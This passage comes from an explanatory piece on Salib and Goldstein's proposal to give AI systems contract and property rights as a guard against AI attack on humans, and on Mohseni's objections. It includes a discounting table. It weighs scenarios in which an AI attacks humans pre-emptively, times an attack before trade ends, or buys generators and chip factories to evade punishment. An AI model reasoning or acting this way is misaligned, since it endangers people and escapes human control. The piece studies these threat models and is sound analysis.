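The total leaves out discounting, though an AI may value later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein think including discounting would generally just mean more contracts were needed. But it can also limit the total value of trade, however long trade continues. The table applies discounting to their figures, assuming trade never ends.

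| How often they trade | AI's gain from each trade | Value of next year's gains compared with this year's | Total value of trade to the AI | Better than 5,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 3 | 90% | About 10,400 | Yes |
| Daily | 3 | 80% | About 4,900 | No |
| Weekly | 3 | 90% | About 1,500 | No |
| Daily | 0.3 | 90% | About 1,040 | No |

Rights therefore work best with a patient AI that trades often and gains a lot each time. Trade must also have no known end date, or the AI will plan to attack just before it. Even when trade is clearly better, an AI that expects humans to attack should attack first, since its payoff would be 1,000 instead of zero. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting AIs rights could help by showing them that humans intend to trade.

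The evidence offered for the proposal is about people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have historically traded with each other have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This is decent evidence that trade can make people less hostile, but it is weaker evidence about an AI, which might have no hostility to lose and might simply compare the totals in the table.

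Humans could also make the rights conditional. Salib and Goldstein suggest that courts stop recognising an AI's contracts and property if it uses its wealth to become more dangerous to humans. They would deny AIs any right to improve themselves, to copy themselves freely or to keep their activities private. Suspending an AI's bank account would harm humans much less than wrecking a grid, and they could repeat this whenever the AI broke the rules. But an AI with property could buy generators and chip factories, which would make it less dependent on trade and harder to punish.

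Mohseni's main objection is that rights to trade protect humans only while trade is worth more to the AI than breaking the rules. Humans may be able to sell their labour long after AIs can do every job better, because an AI's time might be worth more on other tasks. But Mohseni points out that this labour must be worth at least as much to the AI as the resources humans need, and its value may fall towards zero. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails if humans have nothing left to offer. If humans had only land and minerals to sell, trade would stop protecting them once they had sold everything.

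Salib and Goldstein think that point could be a long way off, partly because war would destroy things an AI wants. They note that people who expect to lose a war can burn their own crops to keep them from the enemy. An AI could ignore this danger only if it could win before humans had time to spoil anything. So the threat to wreck the grid could still help protect trade, but only if the AI believed humans would carry it out.
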